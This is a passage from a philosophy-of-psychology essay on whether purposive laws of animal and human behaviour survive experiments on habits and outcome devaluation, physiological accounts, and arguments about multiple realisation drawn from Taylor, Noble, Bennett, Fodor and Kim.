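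Even that goes somewhat beyond the maze results. If most heavily trained rats make the old turn, at least some of their behaviour fits a law about movements better than a law about ends. And a rat that goes to the old place might not be going there for food, but out of a habit of running to the west arm whatever it finds there. The cross-shaped maze separates a movement, turning right, from an achievement, reaching the west arm. To separate an achievement from an action, the experimenter has to change what the rat wants.

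### Making the food aversive

Outcome devaluation does this. The experimenter trains an animal to get a food, then makes the food unattractive in some other setting, and finally lets the animal act again with no food available. Here is how three accounts of the rat in the maze compare:

| What the rat has learned | Start from the south arm, food still attractive | Start from the north arm, food now aversive |
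|---|---|---|
| To turn right at the centre | Turns right, into the east arm | Still turns right |
| To go to the west arm | Turns left, into the west arm | Still goes to the west arm |
| That food is in the west arm, which it enters to get the food | Turns left, into the west arm | Has no reason to enter the west arm |

Changing the start tells the first account from the other two, and only devaluation tells the second from the third.

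Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave the classic demonstration with levers in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and occasionally received another kind for free, regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever. They let some rats eat the earned kind and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, until they refused those pellets. They gave other rats the same aversion to the free kind. When the lever was returned, pressing it no longer delivered pellets, and the rats averse to the earned kind pressed less than those averse to the free kind.

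The test is run without pellets because a press that produced a nasty pellet would itself teach the rat not to press, as Thorndike and Skinner would both expect. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. With the free pellets included, both groups had eaten both foods and both had been ill, so they differed only in whether the bad food was the one that had come from the lever.

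A simple version of the law of effect predicts that the two groups would press equally, since attractive food had followed their presses equally often. A follower of Hull could better explain the difference by saying that the sight of the box revives a faint chewing movement, which now brings on nausea that interferes with pressing. But both groups had eaten both kinds of pellet in that box, so the box should have revived the nausea in both. He would have to say that the lever in particular revives the chewing, which is close to admitting that the rat connects pressing with that food.

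Before the rat can press again, its refusal of the pellets also gives the experimenter evidence of what it wants, which is needed to meet von Wright's objection.

Adams then varied the amount of training in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was aversive. Rats that had made 500 refused the food but kept pressing the lever that used to deliver it, about as much as rats that still liked the food. Psychologists call behaviour like the first group's goal-directed and behaviour like the second group's a habit.

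### Two tests for an intentional action

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes complained that people who described animals in terms of beliefs and desires gave no rule for when to stop. *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (Heyes, 1987) discusses the ethologist Donald Griffin's example of caddis fly larvae, which build protective cases from pieces of leaf in a staggered pattern. If an experimenter trims the front of a finished case smooth, the larva cuts pieces of a new shape and restores the pattern. Griffin thought this flexibility suggested intentional action. Heyes replied that people readily see intentions even in triangles and circles moving on film, so how easily we describe behaviour as intentional is a poor guide to whether it is.

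She and Dickinson proposed a guide in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They would call an animal's behaviour intentional only if it passed two tests:

- The belief criterion: the animal acts because it believes that the action leads to the outcome. If the experimenter changes what the action leads to, and the animal has a chance to learn this, its behaviour should change to suit.
- The desire criterion: the animal acts because it wants the outcome. If the outcome loses its value for the animal, it should act less.

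The two tests correspond closely to the two things that Bennett's repaired law requires: information that the act leads to the goal, and having the goal. A rat that has made 100 presses passes the second test in the form that Adams and Dickinson gave it. It can also pass the first, because rats learn to refrain from pressing when a press cancels food that would otherwise have come.

Even walking up to food can fail the belief criterion. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where a food bowl retreated twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them if they walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. By this criterion, their running doesn't count as trying to get the food, though most people would say without hesitation that a chick running to its food is trying to get it.

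That verdict is open to question, because chicks that have always reached things by approaching them may believe that approach works, and may give up the belief very slowly. A person might also keep pushing at doors for some time in a world where they opened only when one walked away. The belief criterion therefore needs a limit on how long the animal gets to learn, and there is no obvious way to set one. Success is more informative than failure, because behaviour that adjusts to every change in an action's effects is hard to explain without an end, while a failure to adjust may come from either a fixed reaction or a false belief that the animal is slow to give up.

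The larva repairs damage to its case well, but to apply the criteria we would have to know whether it stops making repairs when a repaired case doesn't benefit it.

### Habits in people

We would expect people to behave like Adams's rats, since they often seem to in everyday life, as when they reach for a light switch during a power cut. A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty seemed to confirm this. People pressed buttons to earn snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

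Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), and longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. Two experiments used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task with rewards, and two tried to repeat the 2009 study.

Four laboratories then jointly tested whether more training makes people more habitual, following a plan they had registered in advance. Eva Pool and colleagues reported in 2022 that the amount of training had no overall effect. When they explored the data afterwards, they found signs that more training did make people more habitual if they were low in one kind of stress. This finding needs a separate test, as does any finding about a class chosen after seeing the result.

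One possible explanation is that people in a laboratory are paying attention. They know that somebody has changed the value of the snack and can guess that the change matters. In *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019), Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then switched some of the keys. After long practice, people who had to answer very quickly often pressed the old key. They still had the habit, but with a little more time they could usually override it and press the correct key.

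If that is correct, failing to find habits with a slow test is weak evidence that people lack them. The experiment still doesn't show that training makes people insensitive to devaluation, because Hardwick's group changed which key was correct, not the value of the outcome.

### One kind of press under two laws

If "goal-directed" just means "sensitive to devaluation", the distinction is open to the same charge of circularity as Meehl's reinforcers, and it is useful only if the two kinds of behaviour also differ in other ways.

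Some do, including the number of earlier presses, at least in Adams's rats. Another comes from the brain. Goodman's review links turning in the maze with the dorsolateral striatum, the outer upper part of the striatum. In 2004, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Balleine found that rats with damage to this region still pressed the lever less after devaluation, even after enough training to make intact rats insensitive to devaluation.

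Yutaka Kosaki, John Pearce and Anthony McGregor combined the two tests in 2018. They trained rats to find food in a maze from one start, then tested them from the opposite one after letting some eat their fill of that food. Of the rats that still wanted the food, slightly more went to the old place than made the old turn, while most of those that had eaten their fill made the old turn. Going to the old place therefore depended on wanting the food, but making the old turn apparently didn't.

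So a rat's hundredth press of a lever may fall under a purposive law, while its five-hundredth, made with the same paw, falls under a law that connects the sight of the lever with a movement. A switch records both presses in the same way, and a film might not show any difference either. That may not matter for a law about the rate of pressing. But a psychologist who wants to test whether rats press in order to get food they want can't treat all the presses alike. She has to say in advance how much training the rats will have had, and then find out whether they stop pressing when they no longer want the food.

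## Whether a complete physical account would make purposive laws redundant

Physiologists may one day be able to trace every lever press back through the rat's muscles and nerves. They could then tell whether a press was made for food or out of habit by looking at which parts of the brain produced it, and they could predict both kinds. A psychologist might wonder what use remained for the law that rats press to get food they want.

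A complete physical account could threaten that law in two ways. It might make the law redundant, so that the law was true but we could learn everything in it from physiology. Or it might be incompatible with the law, so that no rat ever pressed a lever for the sake of food. Incompatibility is a much more serious threat, and it needs a separate argument, because one event can have two true descriptions.

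### The exchange between Noble and Taylor

Denis Noble published his criticism of Charles Taylor's book in the journal *Analysis* in 1967. Noble recalls that he took Taylor's defence of purpose to require that behaviour could differ without any corresponding physical difference. As a physiologist, he found this hard to accept.

If there is no gap, a physical statement seems to be available wherever Taylor offers a purposive one. Suppose a rat registers that to get food it has to press a lever in one box, pull a chain in a second and climb to a shelf in a third, and it does so each time. Something in its brain must differ between the boxes, or it would do the same thing in all of them. If the brain states are E1, E2 and E3, and the corresponding behaviours are B1, B2 and B3, a physiologist can say that E1 leads to B1, E2 to B2 and E3 to B3, without mentioning food.

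Taylor replied in the same journal that he didn't need a gap. Every B may have its E. But when we set out the whole series, the behaviours may show a pattern that explains them, while the brain states look disordered. An invented record, with twelve numbered brain cells, shows how this could happen:

| What gets food | What the rat does | Cells active just before |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever | Presses | 2, 7, 11 |
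| Pulling the chain | Pulls | 1, 4, 9 |
| Climbing to the shelf | Climbs | 3, 7, 12 |
| Nothing the rat can do | Grooms | 4, 7, 12 |

The press, the pull and the climb are each what the rat had to do to get food, but the cells' activity in these three trials shares no feature that would separate them from grooming. Cell 7 is active before the press and the climb, but it is silent before the pull and active before grooming.

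If the rat is now put in a box where it has to push a door, the purposive law predicts that it will push the door once it has registered what pushing does. The three physical statements predict nothing here, because none of them is about doors. A physiologist who knew all the rat's wiring could still work out what it would do, but she would have to calculate it without help from her three earlier results.

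Noble answered in a second note that the validity of teleological explanation had become a conceptual issue and was no longer empirical, a view he still holds. That is understandable, since both men now accepted that every B has its E. The remaining question seems to be whether a pattern among the Bs counts as an explanation, and we cannot settle that by recording from a rat's brain.

He is partly right. Someone can always say that the brain states share a property, namely being E1, E2 or E3. To reject this as a trick, we have to defend a standard for what makes a class genuine. But once we have one, such as Goodman's requirement that a class be projectible, we can test whether the brain states meet it. We could give a physiologist recordings from fifty occasions when rats sought food and fifty when they did something else, and have her write a rule in physical terms that separates them.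 She would then use the rule to sort a hundred new recordings, made in boxes new to the rats. If she sorts them correctly, the brain states form a genuine class in physical terms, and Taylor was wrong to suspect that they might not.

If she fails, another physiologist may succeed with a better rule. This fits Taylor's remark that the issue can be decided conclusively in only one direction. An issue that evidence can settle one way is at least partly empirical. Even a successful rule might be compatible with Taylor's main idea, because the property she found could be a state the rat is in whenever it wants food and has registered a way to get it. The resulting theory would be a "centralist" one of the kind Taylor had allowed for, whose laws resemble purposive ones.

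The argument over Taylor's book continued for another decade. D. H. Mellor accused Taylor of two fallacies in the journal *Mind* in 1968, and Holborow's *Mellor's Mistakes about Taylor's The Explanation of Behaviour* (1970) sided with Taylor. Utz's *On Teleology and Organisms* (1977) returned to Noble's original criticism and discussed it alongside the work of von Wright and Larry Wright. *Rejoinder to Utz* (1977) revisited all three notes that Noble and Taylor had exchanged.

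### How Noble changed his mind

Noble now accepts more of Taylor's view than he did in 1967. He says his earlier resistance came from *What is Life?* (1944), in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that large-scale order in an organism comes from order in its molecules. On this view, the cell reads its genetic material in a fixed way, much as an X-ray beam gives a fixed picture of a crystal, and the organism is explained from its molecules up.

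Noble thinks the way cells copy DNA counts against this. Molecules are subject to random variation, and errors in copying DNA would occur about once in ten thousand steps if nothing corrected them. The cell's protein machinery reduces the rate to about one in ten billion, so the system as a whole imposes order on its molecules. Noble concludes that the order we need to explain behaviour exists only at higher levels, which constrain what happens below them. He says Taylor's view of teleology is correct in this sense. He regards one part of the debate as closed, because he thinks it is mathematically impossible to leave out the influence of higher levels on lower ones.

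This is a better argument for higher-level laws than for purposive ones. Noble himself describes how gas molecules moving at random produce a steady pressure in a sealed vessel. The walls constrain the molecules, and we need to know about the walls to predict the pressure, but the vessel has no purpose. A mechanist can include such constraints in the physical account.

Noble's story about squid comes closer to purpose. His old teacher, the zoologist J. Z. Young, discovered a giant nerve fibre in the squid. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to work out equations for the nerve impulse and won a Nobel Prize in 1963. Young reportedly remarked that this was a bit like giving the prize to the typewriter rather than the book's author. As Noble understands him, he meant that the equations explain how the impulse travels but not why the squid has such a fibre, which is to trigger a rapid escape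 by jet propulsion.

Young's point, though, is about why a mechanism exists, while Taylor's laws are about what an animal will do. A squid's giant fibre could exist for the sake of escape and still produce one fixed response to one fixed stimulus, so a physiologist could predict every response without mentioning that it serves escape.

### Bennett's rule and the leopard

Jonathan Bennett thought that the most important part of any theory of purpose was its account of when we may use a purposive law. He proposed accepting one only where no single mechanistic law covers the same class of events. Where one does, "mechanism wins", because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely. He thought mechanism might win even when it needs two or three laws to cover those events.

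Bennett illustrates the rule with an animal that seems to have the goal of escaping leopards. At first, all we can find in common among the occasions for its behaviour is some sign of a leopard, and all we can find in common among its responses is that each tends to get it away. Then we discover that every occasion involved a certain smell, which a chemist can define without mentioning leopards, and that the animal always responded with the same muscular movement, which an anatomist can define without mentioning escape. The law "when it gets this smell, it makes this movement" now covers all the events. Bennett says that we should then give up the law about leopards, because we no longer need it to unify them. He adds that it doesn't matter whether the animal was born with the response or learned it.

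We may still suspect that the animal is avoiding leopards and that we have never seen it do so in any other way. To find out, Bennett says, we have to vary both the evidence for leopards and the means of escape. Suppose the animal is a monkey and the movement is a leap straight upwards, which usually takes it into a tree.

| Situation | Prediction from the smell law | Prediction from the leopard law |
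|---|---|---|
| The smell, with a branch overhead | Leaps up | Leaps up |
| A leopard in view, with the wind carrying its smell away | None | Gets away somehow |
| The smell, with no branch overhead and a hole in the rocks nearby | Leaps up | Goes into the hole |

Bennett allows that the monkey may need a few trials to learn what counts as a sign of a leopard or how to use the hole. If the leopard law holds where the smell law fails or does not apply, we have good reason to use the leopard law. He thinks we could make the same observations without controlling the conditions, provided that we knew which regularities to look for.

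Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, specifies that a single mechanistic law must link inputs of one sensory kind with outputs of one motor kind. "Signs of a leopard" is not a sensory kind, because a growl, a spotted flank and a smell have nothing in common except what they are evidence of. Nor is "getting away" a motor kind, since climbing and hiding are grouped by their likely result. The inputs must also be sorted as the animal senses them. On each occasion we might notice only that another animal looks frightened, while the animal we are studying detects the same smell.

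Verdicts under the rule are a matter of degree. Bennett rejects a purposive law when it coincides with one mechanism, welcomes it when thousands of mechanisms underlie the pattern, and calls many cases in between "so-so". The rule doesn't specify exactly how many mechanisms are enough.

### Objections to the rule

Christopher Peacocke, a British philosopher, objected that the rule would deny purposes to a creature that had only one way of catching flies. Bennett answers that it depends on what sets off the catching. If many different clues lead to the one movement, no single mechanistic law covers the behaviour, so the rule does not deny the creature purposes. If one kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement, he thinks few people would insist that the creature was pursuing flies because of what it wanted and believed. He suggests that people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!"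 if they learned that one fairly simple mechanism controlled the flick of a chameleon's tongue.

Some people might disagree, but most would still say that Hershberger's chicks, which chased a retreating bowl, were trying to get their food. Bennett makes a stronger point when he asks what we gain by mentioning a goal. If a simple law about the fly's position predicts exactly how the chameleon's tongue moves, we can leave out the goal without losing any predictions.

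Bennett also has to explain how we could know that an animal passes his test when we know so little about nervous systems. He points to the variety of animal behaviour. A hungry animal runs, dodges, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still, using different muscles and responding to different sights, smells and sounds. It isn't credible that one mechanism produces all of this. Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its purposes when a physiologist made a discovery. Bennett replied that the animal's status depends on whether there is a single mechanism, regardless of whether we know about it.

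Bennett's test differs slightly from the one implied by Taylor's reply to Noble. Suppose a physiologist found one brain state that occurred whenever the monkey received any sign of a leopard and led to whatever escape was available. The Es in Taylor's series would then be orderly after all. But no single smell or movement would be common to all the episodes, so on Bennett's definition the leopard law would still have no mechanistic rival. We would also need to mention leopards and escape to describe the brain state's causes and effects.

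Bennett himself raises the most serious difficulty, with the example of Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. These happen to be exactly the cities he knows that divide their government into wards. "Joe hates cities with wards" unites the forty cases, but it doesn't explain why he hates Detroit, and it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. In the same way, an animal could contain many separate mechanisms that all happened to lead it to food. It would satisfy the rule as stated so far, but "it is seeking food" would not explain anything it did.

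So he adds that the unity must not be a coincidence. A common cause is not enough. If a single freak mutation had given an animal all its food-getting mechanisms, seeing some of them at work would give us no reason to expect others. Natural selection is enough, since the mechanisms survived because they brought food. When we have seen an animal get food in several ways, we have some reason to expect that it has inherited others. Learning can also be enough, since if an animal drops what fails and keeps what works, we can predict that it will come to use whatever effective methods it has had the chance to discover.

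This also repairs a weakness in Taylor's reply to Noble. A pattern among the behaviours is of little use if it only summarises B1, B2 and B3. It must also lead us to expect B4, and Bennett gives two reasons why it might.

### Doing without the language of ends

Another defence of purposive laws accepts nearly all of the mechanist's case. Beckner (1969), in *Function and teleology*, argued that scientists could drop teleological language altogether, since any phenomenon they describe with it can also be described without it. But he denied that the two descriptions are equivalent, because a scientist who drops teleological language has to classify the parts of the system by a different method.

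The lever, the chain and the shelf in the rat's boxes belong together if we classify them by what they are for, because each is a way to get food. In a physical description, the lever belongs with other rigid bars on pivots, and the chain with other lengths of linked metal. We can state every fact about a particular box either way, but the physical description gives us no reason to group the lever with the chain, so a law about ways to get food becomes a list of facts about bars and links.

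Beckner admitted that he did not see how to prove that a translation must fail. He thought scientists were entitled to design a language that brings out the causal relations that most interest them, and that teleological language was an example. But the choice is less free than this suggests. Our interests may decide which relations we look for, but they don't determine whether a rat pushes a door, so a class picked out by those interests may turn out to be as useless as "preeze".

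In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the particles alone. When a stockbroker orders five hundred shares in General Motors, they can predict each movement of his fingers as he dials and each vibration of his vocal cords as he speaks. Yet they may not see that he could have dialled with a different finger, or used different words, and had the same effect on the market. Dennett says that Martians who missed this would have missed a real pattern, although they had predicted every event in it.

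In another part of the story, a Martian and an ordinary person compete at prediction. A woman answers the telephone, and from her side of the conversation they gather that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine. The person predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict this too, but he has to calculate a vast number of physical interactions. If he didn't know about beliefs and desires, the person's success would look to him like magic.

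A mechanist can reply that we use purposive laws only because we don't know enough physics, and that a better-informed creature would not need them. Bennett thinks that our frequent ignorance of the chemistry would be a weak justification for talking of beliefs and desires if it were the best we had. His own defence doesn't depend on ignorance, because the class of food-seeking episodes would lack a unified chemical explanation even for someone who knew the chemistry of each one.

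The Martians could find out about the share order by calculating what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. For one set of movements after another, they would find that the market did the same thing. To state this as a generalisation, they would have to group together all the movements that amount to ordering those shares. These movements have no physical feature in common, so the Martians would be classifying them by what they bring about, which they didn't need to do for any single prediction. This is still classification by achievement, as with the switch on Skinner's lever. To identify the broker's end in ordering the shares, the Martians would also have to notice that he would have rung again if the line had gone dead.

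A complete physics would make purposive laws redundant for predicting single events, but not for identifying what a class of physically different events had in common. Taylor hoped for a larger role for them, since he thought the *basic* laws of behaviour might be purposive. Bennett concedes that each single event also has a chemical explanation, which is deeper, wider in scope and, other things being equal, preferable.

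### Malcolm's case for incompatibility

None of this would matter if a complete physical account showed that nobody has purposes. Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, finds an early version of the conflict in Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, complains about philosophers who would explain his sitting there by his bones and sinews. He grants that he could not sit there without them, but says they would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago if he had not thought it right to accept the sentence.

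Norman Malcolm thought that a complete physical explanation of behaviour would rule out everyday explanations like "He is climbing the ladder in order to inspect the roof", on which the behaviour occurs so that some state of affairs will come about. The philosopher Douglas Long, in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, sets out Malcolm's argument using a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat. If the man climbs because he intends to get the hat, he would not have climbed without that intention. But suppose the state of his nervous system was sufficient for every movement he made. Then, Malcolm argued, he would have gone up the ladder whether or not he had the intention, so the intention played no part in his going up, and his climb was not an action.

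Malcolm went further and said that mechanism might be true, but that if it were, nobody could assert it, since asserting is something people do on purpose.

The argument's weak step is the inference from "his nervous system was sufficient" to "he would have climbed anyway". In the thermostat, the collisions of air molecules with the metal strip are sufficient to bend it and switch on the boiler. It doesn't follow that the boiler would have come on even in a warm room, because there the molecules would have struck the strip differently. Similarly, if the man had not wanted his hat, his nervous system would presumably have been in a different state, and he would have stayed on the ground.

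Malcolm anticipated a reply of this kind, the theory that an intention *is* a neural state. He objected that an intention has no location in the body. He also thought it hopeless to explain how intending something and being in a certain neural condition, which are such different properties, could be the same property. Long argues that the reply requires only that the man's wanting his hat corresponded to some complex physical condition in him on this occasion. Wanting a hat need not correspond to the same condition in everybody, or even in the same man next week.

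Long also says that reasons and neural causes cannot compete, because they belong to different levels. Physiology explains the movement of the legs, while the intention explains the action of fetching a hat. Kathy Wilkes, an Oxford philosopher whose work Noble discussed in 2022, similarly found it increasingly hard to think of a real case in which the two were rival explanations of exactly the same thing.

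Williamson describes a case, adapted from Dennett, in which a physical explanation displaces a purposive one. A man's arm goes up in a restaurant, and we say that he was signalling to the waiter. Then a neurophysiologist tells us that a freak epileptic discharge in his brain made the muscles contract, and we immediately withdraw our explanation. Now suppose that there was no seizure, and that the neurophysiologist hands us twenty volumes on the pathways in the man's brain that led to the movement. Williamson doesn't see why more detail should make any difference. In both cases, physical causes seem to rule out explaining the movement by the man's reasons.

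The detail does make a difference when we consider other circumstances. The seizure would have raised the arm even if the waiter had gone home, or if the man had been told that in this restaurant one calls the waiter by ringing a bell. If the twenty volumes describe an ordinary signal, we should be able to work out from them that the arm would have stayed down in the first case and reached for the bell in the second. The seizure displaces the purpose because it breaks the connection between the movement and what the man needed to do to get the waiter's attention. Ordinary brain processes bring about that connection. Long makes a related point when he says that we have a right to expect the main features of agency to show up in physical terms, in a way we can understand as parts of action.

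This does not fully meet Williamson's further objection that the compatibilists, including Davidson, end up with epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states have no effects. The man's neural state moves his arm because of its electrical and chemical properties, and the fact that this state is also a desire for attention seems to add nothing. One can answer that the desire makes a difference in the sense that he would not have waved without it, and that this holds for many waves with quite different physical causes. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks a cause must do more than make a difference. Williamson himself requires physical indeterminism and something like causation by the agent, though he admits that indeterminism alone would only make our actions random.

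### Taylor on whether physiology must be mechanistic

Taylor shared some of Malcolm's worry. As Long reports, Taylor compared a person whose behaviour had a complete non-teleological explanation to a mechanical dog built to chase rabbits. Because we could explain the dog's movements without the concept of purpose, he thought its behaviour was not really purposive. If the same were true of us, our everyday concepts of action would apply to us only if their meaning changed. Long agreed about the dog, but on the ground that a device is not a subject of experience. For Bennett, whether the dog's behaviour was purposive would depend on how many mechanisms it took to chase a rabbit.

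Taylor's view fits his reply to Noble only if we distinguish a physical correlate from a physical explanation. He accepted that every behaviour (B) has a physical correlate (E), and thought this would count against purpose only if an orderly set of physical laws related the Es to the Bs. Yet neurophysiology could be orderly in that the same laws about cells and impulses explained each press, pull and climb, but disordered in that the brain states preceding them formed no single class under those laws. Taylor's position in 1967 does not settle whether such a physiology would threaten purpose.

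He returned to the problem in *How is mechanism conceivable?*, a paper from the early 1970s that asks whether a neurophysiological account of human behaviour must be mechanist. He says the common sense of our age is caught in an antinomy, two opposed conclusions that both seem to rest on solid arguments. It seems natural to set no limit on what body chemistry and neurophysiology can explain, and just as natural to insist that people act for reasons.

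His question suggests that the two conclusions conflict only if physiology has to be mechanistic. A physiologist might find that the laws of the nervous system refer to ends. For instance, after an injury the brain might reorganise itself in whatever way restored the use of the hand, with no purely electrical or chemical law covering all the cases. Physiology could then be complete without making purposive laws redundant or false.

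But a chemist could then ask how the brain produced each of these reorganisations, as Noble had asked about the rat's behaviour. If she found a chemical explanation for each one, the law about restoring the hand, like the law about seeking food, would no longer be basic, though it might still unite events that chemistry does not.

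## Whether classes with many physical forms can support laws

A pigeon that sees a hawk coming takes off, and an octopus that sees an eel coming forces water out of its body and shoots backwards. The two movements have almost nothing in common, and the nervous systems that produce them are very different. If we say that both animals are fleeing a predator, we group the movements by what they are for. A chemist could explain each movement without noticing that the two belong together.

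Suppose a psychologist proposes a law about this group: the nearer an animal is to shelter, the closer it lets a predator come before it flees. (The law and its evidence are invented.) This "shelter law" isn't true by definition, since the meaning of "flee" doesn't include when an animal starts. She has tested it on a thousand pigeons, and it has nearly always held. Do these results give her any reason to expect it to hold for octopuses?

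Fleeing looks like a case of multiple realisation, in which one psychological kind occurs in many physical forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a computer and a state of green slime in a creature from another planet. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the debate about mind and body in 1967. He thought pain could not be identified with any physical-chemical state. Jaegwon Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) quotes a passage in which Putnam says that such a state would have to be able to occur in the brain of a mammal, a reptile or an octopus, but not in any creature that can't feel pain.

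### Function first, then mechanism

Jerry Fodor, in *Explanations in Psychology* (1965), had already described how psychologists could study such kinds. He began with the difficulty that the lever press had posed for behaviourists, and compared it with language. "Bank" sounds the same in both its meanings, while "bachelor" and "unmarried man" sound different but mean the same. Similarly, one movement can belong to different kinds of behaviour, and different movements to the same kind.

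Fodor divided psychological explanation into two phases. In the first, the psychologist works out what internal states an animal must have to behave as it does, and describes them only by the part they play in producing behaviour. For the pigeon, she might propose a state of alarm that grows as the hawk approaches. Once the alarm passes a certain level, which is higher when shelter is near, it makes the bird take off. An octopus or a machine could have a state that works this way. In the second phase, a physiologist finds out which mechanism plays this part in the pigeon.

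Fodor compared the phases with two descriptions of an engine part. "Valve lifter" describes what the part does, and "camshaft" describes the thing that does it. We can ask what a camshaft is made of, but it makes no sense to ask what lifting valves is made of. He thought that people who hoped to reduce drives and motives to nerve circuits were making this mistake.

Psychologists and physiologists work on the phases at the same time and can correct each other. If physiologists show that a pigeon's nervous system can't have the states that a first-phase theory requires, the theory is wrong. Fodor also noted that the effects of experience vary between species. Octopuses have trouble learning some discriminations that rats learn easily. So if a pigeon and an octopus both have a state that we classify as alarm, we can't assume that experience changes it the same way in both.

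### Money and "or"

Some laws are simple to reduce to more basic ones. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Ruth Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), explains that chemists can derive this law by identifying baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Each of the cook's kinds matches one chemical kind.

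Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that most sciences above physics are unlikely to reduce in this way. His main example was Gresham's law in economics, which says roughly that bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins with the less valuable metal and keep the others. His argument goes as follows:

1. Every exchange of money is a physical event, and the laws of physics apply to it.
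2. To reduce Gresham's law to physics, we would need a physical kind that matches "exchange of money" as a matter of law, so that it covers every possible exchange as well as the actual ones.
3. People have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signatures on cheques, and they could pay with a great many other things.
4. A physical description of all these payments would be an open-ended list joined by "or".
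5. Such a list is not a physical kind, so it can't appear in a law of physics.
6. Gresham's law therefore doesn't reduce to a law of physics, even though physics applies to every event it covers.

The fifth step needs the most defence. Fodor points out that it is a law that sunlight on green plants makes them produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. We can join these into the statement that sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. The statement is true, but he doesn't think it is a third law. He admits that he can't define a law independently of a kind, since by "kinds" he means roughly the classes that appear in laws.

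His account explains why the laws of psychology have exceptions. If a parasite has damaged the nerves to a pigeon's wings, the bird may see the hawk and stay where it is. The shelter law fails, but no law of physiology does, and a physiologist can explain what happened. We could avoid such exceptions by treating every mechanism of escape as a separate kind of behaviour, but then we would lose the general law about fleeing that the psychologist wanted.

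Fodor also denied that we need psychology only because brains are hard to observe. He thought that even if we could see every nerve cell, neurology might not sort events into the kinds that psychological laws require. Barry Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that when Fodor defended psychology's independence from neurology against Kim, he wavered between a claim about what we can know and a claim about how the world is.

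### Kim's dilemma

Kim accepted for the sake of argument that mental states have many physical forms, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He started from jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. If we discovered that millions of green samples of jade were all jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about the colour of nephrite. "Jade" is therefore not projectible, because the samples we have seen give us no reason to expect the same of the others.

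Ned Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version of the problem. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis took ibuprofen and it helped all of them. They also belong to the class of people who have "arthritis or lupus". If that class were projectible, these results would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although nobody in the study had been treated for lupus.

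A class can support laws even if its description contains the word "or". We could describe emeralds as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds" and still learn about all of them from the African ones. Kim says this works because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not.

He then applies this to the mind. Suppose that whenever a predator alarms an animal, the animal is in one of the brain states on a long list, which includes the pigeon's state and the octopus's. If these states are as different as jadeite and nephrite, the list can't appear in a law. But "alarm" covers exactly the same cases as the list, so it can't appear in a law either. If we insist that alarm is a proper kind, we have to say the same of the list, and Fodor loses his reason for denying that psychology reduces to physiology. Block describes this as a dilemma in which both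 options favour reductionism.

Kim thought that mental kinds, like jade, probably can't support laws. If pain makes people anxious, it does so because of how human brains are wired, and we shouldn't expect the same of a Martian with different wiring. By this reasoning, the psychologist's thousand pigeons give her no evidence about octopuses, just as the samples of jadeite give no evidence about nephrite.

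### Laws for one species

Kim proposed that psychology should have laws limited to a species, or to animals with one type of physical structure, rather than conclude that it is a pseudo-science. "Pigeons let a hawk come closer when they are near shelter" could be such a law, and physiologists might derive it from how the pigeon's brain works. A law about octopuses would need its own evidence and derivation. He called these derivations "local reductions".

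A species may still be too large a group. Block notes that different people's brains carry out reading in different ways, and that people who lose an ability through brain injury often recover it by other neural means. Kim replies that neuroscientists evidently find members of a species similar enough to make research on a whole species worthwhile, and that if they did not, each individual's psychology would still reduce to that individual's physiology. The second reply protects his view of reduction, but a law about one pigeon wouldn't help predict another's behaviour.

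Other critics asked what pain in dogs and pain in people would have in common if each reduced to something different. Kim replied that they share a pattern of causes and effects, which is all someone who defines pain by its function can ask for. We apply the word "pain" by looking for that pattern, but the word need not name a single kind in nature, just as "jade" covers two different minerals.

The dispute matters less if multiple realisation is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some reductionists now question whether mental states are multiply realised at all. Even if they are not, escape behaviour still seems to be, since it is hard to believe that the pigeon and the octopus escape by the same mechanism.

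### How different mechanisms come to behave alike

A better reply to Kim uses his own example of jade. Suppose that every jade pendant we have examined took a good polish, and that all of them were jadeite. We would still have some reason to expect a nephrite pendant to take a polish, because carvers reject stones that don't. Their choices make pendants of the two minerals alike in this respect, whatever the minerals' structures.

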